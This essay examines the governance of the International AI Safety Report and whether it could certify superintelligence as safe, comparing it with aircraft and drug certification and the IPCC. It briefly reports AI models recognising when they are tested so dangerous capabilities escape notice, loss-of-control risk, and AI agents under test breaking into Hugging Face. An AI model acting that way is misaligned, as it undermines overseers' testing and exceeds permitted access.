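# Governance and independence of the International AI Safety Report, and whether it could certify superintelligence as safe

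## The report and the proposed ban on superintelligence

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring summary of published research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as producing text, images or computer code. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and methods for managing those risks. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023 with the support of the other countries at an international summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a short appeal for a ban on superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the technology can be built safely. The appeal does not specify who would determine whether scientists agree. This raises the question of whether the report could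 do so, since it already sets out for governments what researchers know about AI risk and where they disagree.

### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

On 1 November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, committed themselves in the Bletchley Declaration to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. The next day they agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, but it would produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. As host, the UK chose Bengio as chair and undertook to set up a secretariat.

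Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that the idea for the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. He said in the same speech that new AI Safety Institutes in Britain and the United States would test companies' models before release. The summit therefore separated reviewing research from testing AI systems, although the British institute later housed the report's secretariat.

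Five publications have followed.

- The interim version came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, give the number of contributing experts as 75. The series took its present name with the next publication.
- The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) credits 100 experts, apparently a rounded figure, since Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key* counts 96 authors and 298 pages.
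- The first key update, a supplement between editions, dealt with new capabilities and what they imply for risk. A technology blog, intltechventures (2025), dates it to 15 October 2025.
- The second key update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).
- The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) puts the number of experts involved at over 100. The edition itself, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), runs to about 156 pages before its references.

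No further edition or key update seems to have appeared in the rest of 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the next summit in the series will be held in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The interim version and both full editions came out in time for a summit, so a third edition might be expected before Geneva, though none seems to have been announced yet.

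### The people who produce it

Bengio, a Université de Montréal professor and Turing Award winner, has ultimate responsibility for the report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, which sets out the report's rules of procedure, also gives him the final say when his advisers cannot agree.

Those advisers form the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

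The secretariat convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. For the second edition, nine of its staff worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). Another five worked at Mila, the AI research institute Bengio founded in Montreal.

A team of just over 30 people wrote the text. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, led the team for the second edition, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and research non-profits. Specialists in each subject reviewed the early drafts. A separate group of 24 senior advisers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, then read the consolidated draft, as did the advisory panel and representatives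 of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the chair decided which comments to accept.

### A narrower scope in 2026

The first edition described what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and what techniques exist to reduce them. It treated risk broadly, covering bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental impact of AI. The second edition leaves out those four subjects and concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities.

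Bengio gives two reasons in his foreword for narrowing the report. Careful analysis is more valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would complement other efforts, in particular the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that Bengio is one of that panel's two co-chairs. He does not mention that the change also brought the report back towards its original terms, since the 2023 commission had asked for a narrowly defined review of frontier models.

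The remaining risks fall under three headings. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Systemic risks now consist of effects on employment and human autonomy. Loss of control, the subject closest to any argument about superintelligence, takes up about eight pages. Another chapter considers how capabilities might develop by 2030. Progress could stall, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

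The second edition also describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and a government that waits may leave people exposed to those risks. The report sets out the evidence and leaves the choice to governments. Supporters of the proposed ban have made that choice for superintelligence, which they say nobody should build until the evidence is available.

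### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute organised the appeal of 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* cites the Center's own 2023 letter on the risk of human extinction as a forerunner. The newsletter reports more than 50,000 signatures for the new appeal, with signatories ranging from Nobel laureates to religious leaders. The count on the Statement's page later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō.

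The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place at least until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in".

A short preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat every mathematician and programmer but did worse than people at other intellectual work would not qualify, nor would one that only matched the best human at every task. The definition depends only on capability, not on whether the system has its own goals, how its developers built it or what people use it for.

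The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a government could accept that both hold and still keep the ban. The first requires a forecast. Because the prohibition covers development, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be safe and controllable before anyone had built or tested one. They could test weaker systems and study methods of control, but they would then have to argue from those results to a system more capable than any of its examiners. The second condition is not a scientific matter. Its origin is clearer from the press release that accompanied the appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which criticizes companies for pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

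The Statement does not say who would impose the ban or who would declare that a consensus exists. It also does not say what share of scientists would make a consensus broad, which disciplines count, or how anyone would measure buy-in. The organisers wrote a petition, where these omissions matter less than they would in a law. Their stated aim is to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A government that wanted to turn the Statement into law would have to settle these questions itself.

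### Why the report comes to mind

The report is an obvious place to look for the first condition, a broad scientific consensus. Its founders modelled it on a body that exists to state scientific consensus. Sunak said so at Bletchley Park, and Bengio cites the same inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The guiding principles, as summarised in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), ask the writers to acknowledge where and why experts differ, which anyone checking for a broad consensus would need to know. The nominating governments include China as well as the UK and the EU, so a finding in the report would not come from only one country or company. Since the second edition, the report has concentrated on frontier risks, which are the risks at issue in the argument about superintelligence.

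The report is far from perfectly suited to this role. It summarises published research, and there can be no published tests of a system that does not exist. It has no means of gauging public support, so the second condition would need a different judge however the first was judged. The second edition also states that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it.

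Nobody appears to have proposed giving the report this role. The Statement does not mention it, and the 2023 commission did not foresee it. Recent calls for stronger international oversight have either proposed a different body or not specified one. In September 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the online platform Hugging Face, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew attention to a call for states to explore a new international institution. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, it would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The same call urges states to "build on existing international mechanisms", which could include the report, but dpa-AFX does not mention the report. That November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked for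 a framework with credible, independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) does not connect that request with the report either.

The question is therefore hypothetical, and it is most useful as a test of the report's structure. The second edition does not show a consensus on safe superintelligence. In it, Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed.

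Suppose instead that governments had adopted the ban, years of further research had gone well, and a later edition stated that scientists now broadly agree superintelligence can be built safely and controllably. Companies could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on that statement, and it could affect the security of rival states. Whether they and the public accepted it would depend partly on the evidence, which few of them could check. They would also consider who wrote the statement, who could change it, who chose and paid the people involved, and what those people had said about superintelligence beforehand.

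## The difference between assessing and certifying

If the International AI Safety Report stated that scientists broadly agree developers can build superintelligence safely, that would be an ordinary assessment. If a ban then ended because of that statement, the statement would be serving as a certification.

An assessment summarises what research shows, including where researchers disagree, and no permission depends on it. Policy advice recommends what someone should do. Certification is a finding that something meets a stated safety standard, and permission to build or use it depends on that finding. For example, given the evidence that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, an assessor would describe how strong that evidence is. An adviser might urge governments to pay for better tests. A certifier would have to decide whether a particular model's test results were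 good enough to allow its release.

The report is designed as an assessment, and the UK government's rules of procedure bar it from recommending policy. In the second edition, the same limit applies to the advisory panel, whose members gave "technical feedback only".

A legislature could nevertheless turn the report into a certificate by passing a law that ends the ban once the report records a consensus. The writers' task would look the same as before.

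### Six points of comparison

The International AI Safety Report assesses what researchers know about general-purpose AI as a class of technology, whereas a certifier decides whether a particular thing meets the rules. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a study for the US Congress, describes three separate approvals by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the certifier in American aviation. Type certification covers an aircraft's design, production certification covers the manufacturer's ability to build it reliably, and airworthiness certification covers each finished aircraft. A general statement that developers can build superintelligence safely would match none of these, because it would not refer to a particular design, manufacturer or finished system.

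Certification also requires a standard written beforehand. Large passenger aircraft must meet a dedicated part of the federal regulations. When a design has features that the regulations do not cover, the FAA can issue "special conditions", extra criteria meant to give an equivalent level of safety. The FAA increasingly relies on them as flight controls become automated.

The report's rules require high-quality sources, though not always peer-reviewed ones, but they set no standard for the safety of an AI system. The writers could not easily borrow such a standard from elsewhere. In a foreword to the second edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and notes that they have few quantitative benchmarks. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary. Special conditions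 would be of limited help, because they depend on an accepted level of safety that the new thing can match.

Assessing and certifying differ just as much in access to evidence. The FAA reviews a manufacturer's engineering data and carries out inspections and tests. It also issues experimental certificates for research aircraft, so engineers can fly a prototype and collect data before the design has its type certificate. A ban on developing superintelligence would not allow an equivalent stage.

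The report's writers work mainly from published research. Their rules give them no right to inspect a model or see a company's internal test results. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry reviewers of the second edition. Those reviewers could choose whether to share what they knew when correcting a draft. The UK AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat, tests advanced models, but the rules give the secretariat administrative duties and do not mention passing test results to the writers.

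An assessment can succeed by accurately describing an even split among experts. A certifier has to grant or refuse an application, so it needs a rule for deciding doubtful cases. The second edition describes a doubtful case from 2025, when several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It does not assess whether the companies should have released them. A certifier would have had to decide whether to refuse models when tests could not rule out the danger, and whether the safeguards changed that decision. In aviation, much of the burden of proof falls on the applicant. A manufacturer that alters a certified design must generally show that the changes comply.

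The report has no legal effect, so a government can ignore an edition without breaking any rule. By contrast, an airline cannot put a new aircraft into service without the FAA's certificates. A refusal keeps the manufacturer out of the market, and a mistaken approval exposes passengers to whatever hazards the FAA missed.

Finally, new facts affect a report and a certificate differently. The report's writers can put them in the next edition or a key update, and the old edition remains a fair record of what researchers knew at the time. A certificate stays in force, so the certifier has to keep monitoring what it certified. Elias explains that a type certificate usually remains valid indefinitely, although the FAA can suspend or revoke it. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures, and the FAA can respond with an "airworthiness directive", an order to inspect, repair or replace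 a part.

That process works only if people can reach the faulty machine and stop using it. If a superintelligence were beyond its developers' control, revoking its certificate would achieve nothing. A certifier of superintelligence would therefore have to get its first decision right far more reliably than the FAA does.

### Why bias matters more to a certifier

A biased assessment can do harm, especially when many governments read it, but readers can check the cited studies, compare it with other reviews and discount what they distrust. A certificate is meant to spare people that work. Few passengers could judge the engineering data behind an aircraft, so they rely on others to judge it.

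A calculation with invented figures shows how much can depend on that judgement. Suppose developers propose 1,000 AI systems, of which 20% are unsafe, and a certifier passes 80% of the safe ones. If the certifier is careful, it mistakenly passes 5% of the unsafe ones. Under pressure from developers or governments, it passes 15% of them.

| Invented figures | Careful certifier | Certifier under pressure |
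|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass, out of 800 | 640 | 640 |
| Unsafe systems that pass, out of 200 | 10 | 30 |
| All certified systems | 650 | 670 |
| Share of certified systems that are unsafe | about 1.5% | about 4.5% |

The pressure has roughly tripled the danger of relying on a certificate, but an outsider would see little change because the overall pass rate has risen only from 65% to 67%. People would learn of the added danger when certified systems began to fail.

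With superintelligence, the chance that even one unsafe system gets through may matter more than the percentage. If developers built ten of the certified systems and the certifier's errors were independent, the chance that at least one was unsafe would rise from about 14% to about 37%.

A bias towards refusal also has drawbacks, and it does not automatically make a certificate more trustworthy. Suppose the certifier passed only 40% of safe systems and still passed 5% of unsafe ones. About 3% of certified systems would then be unsafe, twice the share under the careful certifier, and people would lose the benefits of many safe systems. A stricter certifier would normally catch more unsafe systems as well, but strictness helps only if it improves the certifier's ability to tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

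### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. A manufacturer such as Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who check designs against FAA requirements. Boeing pays these employees, known as authorised representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

Congress encouraged the arrangement. Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*, a copy of the relevant federal law with its amendments, shows that the statute once required the FAA to "delegate fully" certain functions to the manufacturers. In October 2018, Congress passed an act pushing the FAA to make full use of delegation, too late to affect the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had approved that plane in March 2017 as an amended version of a 1967 design.

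On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the two accidents killed all 346 people on board. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It acted on readings from a single sensor, which were false on both flights. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had acted.

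The most detailed account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It describes several cases in which authorised representatives learned of a problem and apparently did not tell the FAA.

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew that Boeing had this evidence, and investigators found no sign that any of them passed it on.
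- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing did not properly address them, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

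Some of this conduct broke no FAA rule. The investigators also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured employees' perceptions, not how many unsafe designs were approved. It does show that employees at a real certifier reported pressure like that in the invented example.

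Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA also made two mistakes that a certifier staffed entirely by public employees could have made. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. FAA officials also agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had just approved a more powerful version of it.

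The Department of Transportation's inspector general was less critical of individuals. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, made a similar point when he called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", as quoted by Good Morning America. A product can meet a standard and still be unsafe if the standard does not cover what goes wrong.

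The inspector general also criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft models. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on changed designs. An AI certifier would soon face the same difficulty, because developers often release new versions of their models and somebody would have to decide when a new version needs a new certificate.

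In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which removed the instruction to delegate fully. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* explains that the FAA may no longer delegate the review of key safety features to manufacturers, though it may still delegate less critical matters. The FAA must also authorise the members of each manufacturer's unit directly.

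According to Elias, the act also makes it unlawful to interfere with those members' duties, including by giving them work unrelated to certification. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the law, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), says that the FAA must audit each manufacturing unit at least once every seven years and assign safety advisers to unit members at certain manufacturers.

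Manufacturers still employ the people who do the delegated checks. Congress evidently judged that the FAA could not manage without them. A certifier of advanced AI might well face the same choice, since many of the people who best understand a new model work for the company that built it. A sensible limit, suggested by the 2020 act, is to let company staff help with routine checks but have the certifier's own staff judge the features that matter most for safety.

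### Medicines and company fees

In drug regulation, unlike in the Boeing case, companies pay for most of the review but don't employ the reviewers, who work for the government at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts spending on the review of human drugs at $1.76 billion in fiscal year 2025. Company fees paid for 77% of it, up from 74% in 2021.

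Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when slow drug reviews were a serious concern. A company pays one fee when it applies and an annual fee for each approved product. For fiscal year 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4,682,003 and the annual fee is $442,213, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*.

Several features of the system weaken the link between a payment and a decision. Applicants owe the application fee when they submit, whether or not the FDA later approves the drug. The fees go into a common pool, and the FDA stresses that they are not a charge for a particular service. The agency can spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review. In 2025 the minimum was about $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

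Approving one more drug should do little for the FDA's budget over time, even though the agency aims to raise 80% of its fee revenue from annual fees on products it has already approved. A formula in the law sets the total that the FDA should collect each year, and the agency sets its fees to reach that total.

The remaining pressure on the FDA is less direct. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* explains that the agency accepted performance goals for reviewing drugs along with the money. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency and industry discuss what the fees should pay for. Slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* state that these talks involve "no discussion of policy". The talks do cover staffing and the review process, which can affect how much time a reviewer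 has to find a problem. The FDA's current authority to collect fees expires on 30 September 2027, and the agency has a strong interest in renewal because fees fund three-quarters of its drug review work.

BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the fee system with substantially eliminating the "drug lag", the delay before new medicines reached American patients, and says the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve them. BIO represents companies that benefit from quick approval, and faster approval doesn't show that reviews stayed as rigorous. The agency might have hired enough reviewers to do the same work sooner, or it might have become more willing to approve doubtful drugs.

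To tell these apart, researchers have to look at what happened to drugs after approval, for example how often the FDA withdrew them or added serious warnings. That comparison is difficult because the fees came with new performance goals and more staff. Neither approval times alone nor the large share of fees in the budget can show whether company funding is harmless or has corrupted the FDA's decisions.

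A certifier of superintelligence could copy the pooled fees and the minimum of public funding, but it would have far fewer payers. Drug companies paid annual fees on 2,781 products in 2025, so the FDA can disappoint any one applicant without risking much of its income. Only a handful of companies might apply to build superintelligence, so one company's withdrawal, or the threat of it, could put a large part of the certifier's income at risk.

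### What a certified consensus would certify

Neither the FAA nor the FDA approves a product just because engineers or doctors generally believe that such a product could be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, relies partly on scientific consensus, that is, on what scientists believe.

Somebody could establish that fact with a survey. They would choose which scientists to ask, agree on the question, set a threshold of perhaps 90% and count the answers. If 95% said that developers would build superintelligence safely, the certificate would be correct, even if the first system then escaped human control. The scientists would have been badly mistaken, but the certifier would have reported their opinion accurately.

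Agreement among scientists is good evidence that a system is safe when they have examined strong data and reached their views separately. It is much weaker evidence when they all depend on the same few tests, particularly tests a company ran on its own models. The FAA agreed with Boeing that the 737 MAX was safe, but its agreement added little because the agency relied so heavily on what Boeing had told it.

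There are still reasonable arguments for certifying the expert consensus. Nobody can inspect a system before it exists, and there is no accepted standard for safe superintelligence, so informed opinion may be the best evidence a government can get. This option is also the closest to the report's present work, since the UK government's rules already require the writers to state clearly where expert consensus exists.

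The drawback is that permission would then depend on scientists' opinions, which companies would have a reason to influence. They could fund favourable research, hire critics or argue about who counts as an expert. And if the system failed, nobody would have vouched for the system itself.

A scientific consensus that a safe method exists would also not establish that a particular developer will use it properly, since a company might ignore it to save time. Read literally, the Statement requires a forecast that also covers how companies and governments will behave, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority.

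Under the Statement's wording, a certifier would be certifying that scientists agree. Before anyone built a particular system, the public would also need a finding about that system and its developer. A government could require a consensus before lifting the general ban, and then require each project to get approval from a body with a written standard and a right to inspect. The International AI Safety Report could plausibly describe the consensus, but its writers have neither the standard nor the access needed to approve a project.

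## The chair's final say and how dissent is recorded

The chair would have the final say over any statement in a future edition that scientists broadly agree superintelligence can be built safely. The UK government published the report's rules on 1 February 2024. The last 18 of the 33 short numbered paragraphs set out who does what, and they leave most of the important decisions to the chair.

### The chair's powers

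Under paragraph 16, the chair has ultimate responsibility for a report from beginning to end. Paragraph 17 gives the chair final authority over the report's scope, the membership of its writing group and its content, including the final wording. The chair also appoints the senior advisers who guide the writers. These choices must follow the rules' general principles, which call for experts with a breadth of views. The secretariat can advise on the choice of writers.

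The advisory panel has much less power. It advises the chair on content and should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. The chair picks the authors, runs the meetings where government nominees criticise the drafts, and settles any dispute that follows.

Control over scope may matter as much as control over wording. Yoshua Bengio limited the interim version to general-purpose AI and defended that decision in its closing note. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition followed what he calls "extensive consultation". If a law tied the ban on superintelligence to the report, a chair who thought it too early to assess whether superintelligence is safe could leave the question out of the next edition, and the ban would continue without anyone having judged the evidence.

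The chair can add to the report at short notice, as Bengio did with the January 2025 edition. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a "Chair's note" about the results before the UK government published the edition, eight weeks after the writing ended. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of the results was out of reach, and he asked readers to keep the new capabilities in mind when reading the report's risk assessments.

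Readers benefited from the note, and a committee that had to agree on every sentence might not have produced it in time. The chair's freedom to make late additions would be more worrying in a certificate. The rules entitle the panel to see a near-final version of the report but do not require the chair to show the panel later additions, so a chair could qualify or strengthen a finding after the panel had finished commenting.

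Every full edition also carries a statement that the independent experts writing it had full discretion over its content, "collectively" in 2025 and "jointly" in 2026. This seems to conflict with paragraph 17, which lets the chair overrule all of them. Most likely, the statement describes the writers' freedom from governments and companies, while paragraph 17 settles who decides within the team. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the interim version and the first full edition that the UK government had agreed to the writers' "complete independence". Neither he nor the rules explain what happens when a writer disagrees with the chair.

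### How a chair is appointed or removed

The 2024 rules presuppose a chair but do not specify how to choose one, how long the appointment lasts or who could end it. They also do not provide for a deputy.

The UK chose Bengio as chair in 2023, and what is known about his term since then comes from government announcements. When the first full edition came out, the UK government announced that he would continue as chair "for 2025". In the same sentence, it said it had agreed with the participating countries that the UK would keep providing the secretariat. It is unclear whether those countries also agreed to keep Bengio or the UK was simply telling them he would stay.

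He was still chair when the second edition appeared in February 2026. Planning for that edition had begun a year earlier, so the 2025 appointment covered most of the work. There seems to be no public record of a further extension, or of anyone considering another candidate.

The UK government also says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed on the rules, so the first chair helped to set the extent of his own powers. The nominees of some 30 governments agreed to the rules too, which makes his role less troubling, but it still means that nobody wrote them with a bad chair in mind.

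Without a removal procedure, governments that dislike a finding cannot vote the chair out. They can still put pressure on a chair whose appointment lasts a year, because whoever decides on renewal can refuse it without giving a reason. This may be tolerable for a report that governments are free to ignore. A chair whose finding could open or close an industry would need a longer fixed term, and governments would need a way to remove the chair for misconduct but not for an unwelcome conclusion.

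### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

Paragraph 15 limits the rules on organisation and disputes to the "first two iterations of the first report", which were the interim version of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025. Under paragraph 14, the rules should have been reviewed and updated before any further report.

No updated version of the rules seems to have been published. The UK government logs changes to the web page that carries them, and the latest entry, from 4 July 2025, records a new list of panel members but no new procedures. Work on the second edition was under way by then. The page mentions that edition and still presents the 2024 document as the account of how the report will work, so officials apparently regarded the old rules as current even though those rules had expired by their own terms. The participants may also have agreed new rules without publicising them.

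Practice has changed since the 2024 rules. The second edition has lead writers and chapter leads, and two advisers to the chair served during its planning phase. None of these roles appears in the rules.

The panel's role also looks narrower as described in the later publications. The January 2025 edition lists the panel's members and explains only that governments and international organisations nominated them. The first key update, which the UK government published that October, adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the second edition repeats this. Under the 2024 rules, the panel advises on content, which could include the report's tone or choice of subjects. It is unclear whether members may still object to such things, which were the subject of the only formal objections known so far.

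### Ireland's objections in 2024

Under paragraphs 31 to 33, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring disagreeing panel members to a consensus. If meetings do not produce one, the chair makes the final decision. The panel then receives a near-final version, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A note does not change the main text, and the chair does not have to respond to it.

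Consensus in these paragraphs means agreement among the nominees on a draft. The rules separately require the report to identify consensus among researchers, and the two can differ. The nominees could all accept a paragraph saying that researchers are deeply divided, or disagree about a sentence that nearly every researcher would accept.

The interim version contains a page headed "Differing views", between Bengio's closing note and the glossary, where panel members could have their remaining disagreements noted. The only member to do so was Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, who made two entries.

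In the first, he objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text described the future of AI as open. But he thought the language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

In his other entry, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover the regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments carried out before companies develop and deploy AI systems, and called their absence a significant omission.

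The interim version prints both entries without a reply. Bengio's note just before them lists improvements he wanted in the next edition, including fuller treatment of environmental effects and the global "AI divide", but does not mention human rights assessments. No section heading in the January 2025 edition refers to human rights or education, although the text may still cover them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues moved away from what Seoighe had asked for by listing human rights among the broader concerns they leave to other assessments, such as the UN panel's.

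Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" section in its contents, but the rules also allow footnotes, so dissent may be recorded there. Even a complete absence of notes would not prove agreement, since members may have seen little point in a note that nobody had to answer. They may also have settled their differences in meetings. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but do not say who disagreed about what. The corresponding page of the 2026 edition has no such statement. A government can also choose not to take part, and the United States is not in the 2026 list of nominating countries.

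Seoighe's two entries concerned tone and coverage. No nominee is known to have used the rule to dispute the report's science, which is the kind of dissent that would matter most for a certificate. Suppose five panel members added footnotes rejecting a sentence that recorded a broad consensus on safe superintelligence. The chair could keep the sentence, and the rules would not help a government decide whether the consensus was still broad. Writers and senior advisers who rejected the sentence would have no right to a footnote, because paragraph 33 covers only the panel.

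### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC, the climate body that inspired the report, gives governments far more control over its most widely read text.

The IPCC's members are governments, which elect its chair. Scientists write its reports, and each major report comes with a short Summary for Policymakers. The authors draft this summary, and governments comment on it in writing. Delegates then meet the authors for several days to go through the summary line by line. Delegates can propose new wording, and the authors advise whether it still matches the evidence in the full report. Smaller groups work on disputed passages. The aim is a text that every government present can accept.

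At the IPCC, governments accept the long report behind the summary without debating each line. If they cannot agree on a text, the rules allow the IPCC to record differing views. In practice, delegates tend to keep negotiating until they find acceptable wording or drop the passage.

In April 2014, for example, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on reducing greenhouse gas emissions. The draft included figures showing how emissions had changed in groups of countries sorted by income. Some governments objected because these groupings could influence who would have to cut emissions under the climate agreement then being negotiated, and the delegates removed the figures. The data remained available in the longer report.

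Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained about the same meeting in an open letter. He wrote that governments approved the summary's section on his subject only after removing almost three-quarters of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. By his account, delegates cut whatever made any one government uncomfortable. He was defending his own work, but his account fits the incentives of a procedure that lets one determined delegation hold up a sentence.

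The IPCC's procedure does have a considerable advantage, because a government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily claim later that foreign scientists imposed it. This advantage has limits. Governments approved an IPCC summary on 1.5°C of global warming in October 2018, but at the UN climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

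### A veto for every government or a decision by one person

When the chair has the final say, an assessment can be blunt and appear on time, and no government can remove a figure that embarrasses it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, argued for keeping an annual, scientist-led report on the risks of advanced AI separate from a broader UN process, because a dedicated body could work faster and in more technical depth. It also wanted the report to include more of the world and to have a permanent institutional home. The drawback of giving the chair the final say is that governments have little stake in the result, and readers who distrust the chair have little reason to trust the wording.

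A certificate changes the balance, because the ban would stay in place until someone made a positive finding. Under the report's present rules, a company or a single powerful state that wanted a false finding would only have to persuade the chair. If every government had to approve the finding, it would have to persuade or deceive all of them, and would struggle to do so.

On the other hand, a veto for every government could block a true finding. A country that was behind in AI might refuse to approve it to hold back a rival. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 30 governments independently had a 2% chance of blocking a sound finding for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one would block it is about 45%.

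The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a compromise for a UN panel. An advisory council could change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. It would try to approve the final text by consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds vote, and the proposal provides for notes of dissent. The initiative acknowledges that this might differ from the IPCC's practice, and compares it with the UN General Assembly, which decides its most important questions by the same majority.

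With 30 members, such a council would need 20 votes to approve a report, so 11 members could block it but a single government could not. Under the International AI Safety Report's rules, the 30 members could not overrule the chair even unanimously, although each could have an objection printed.

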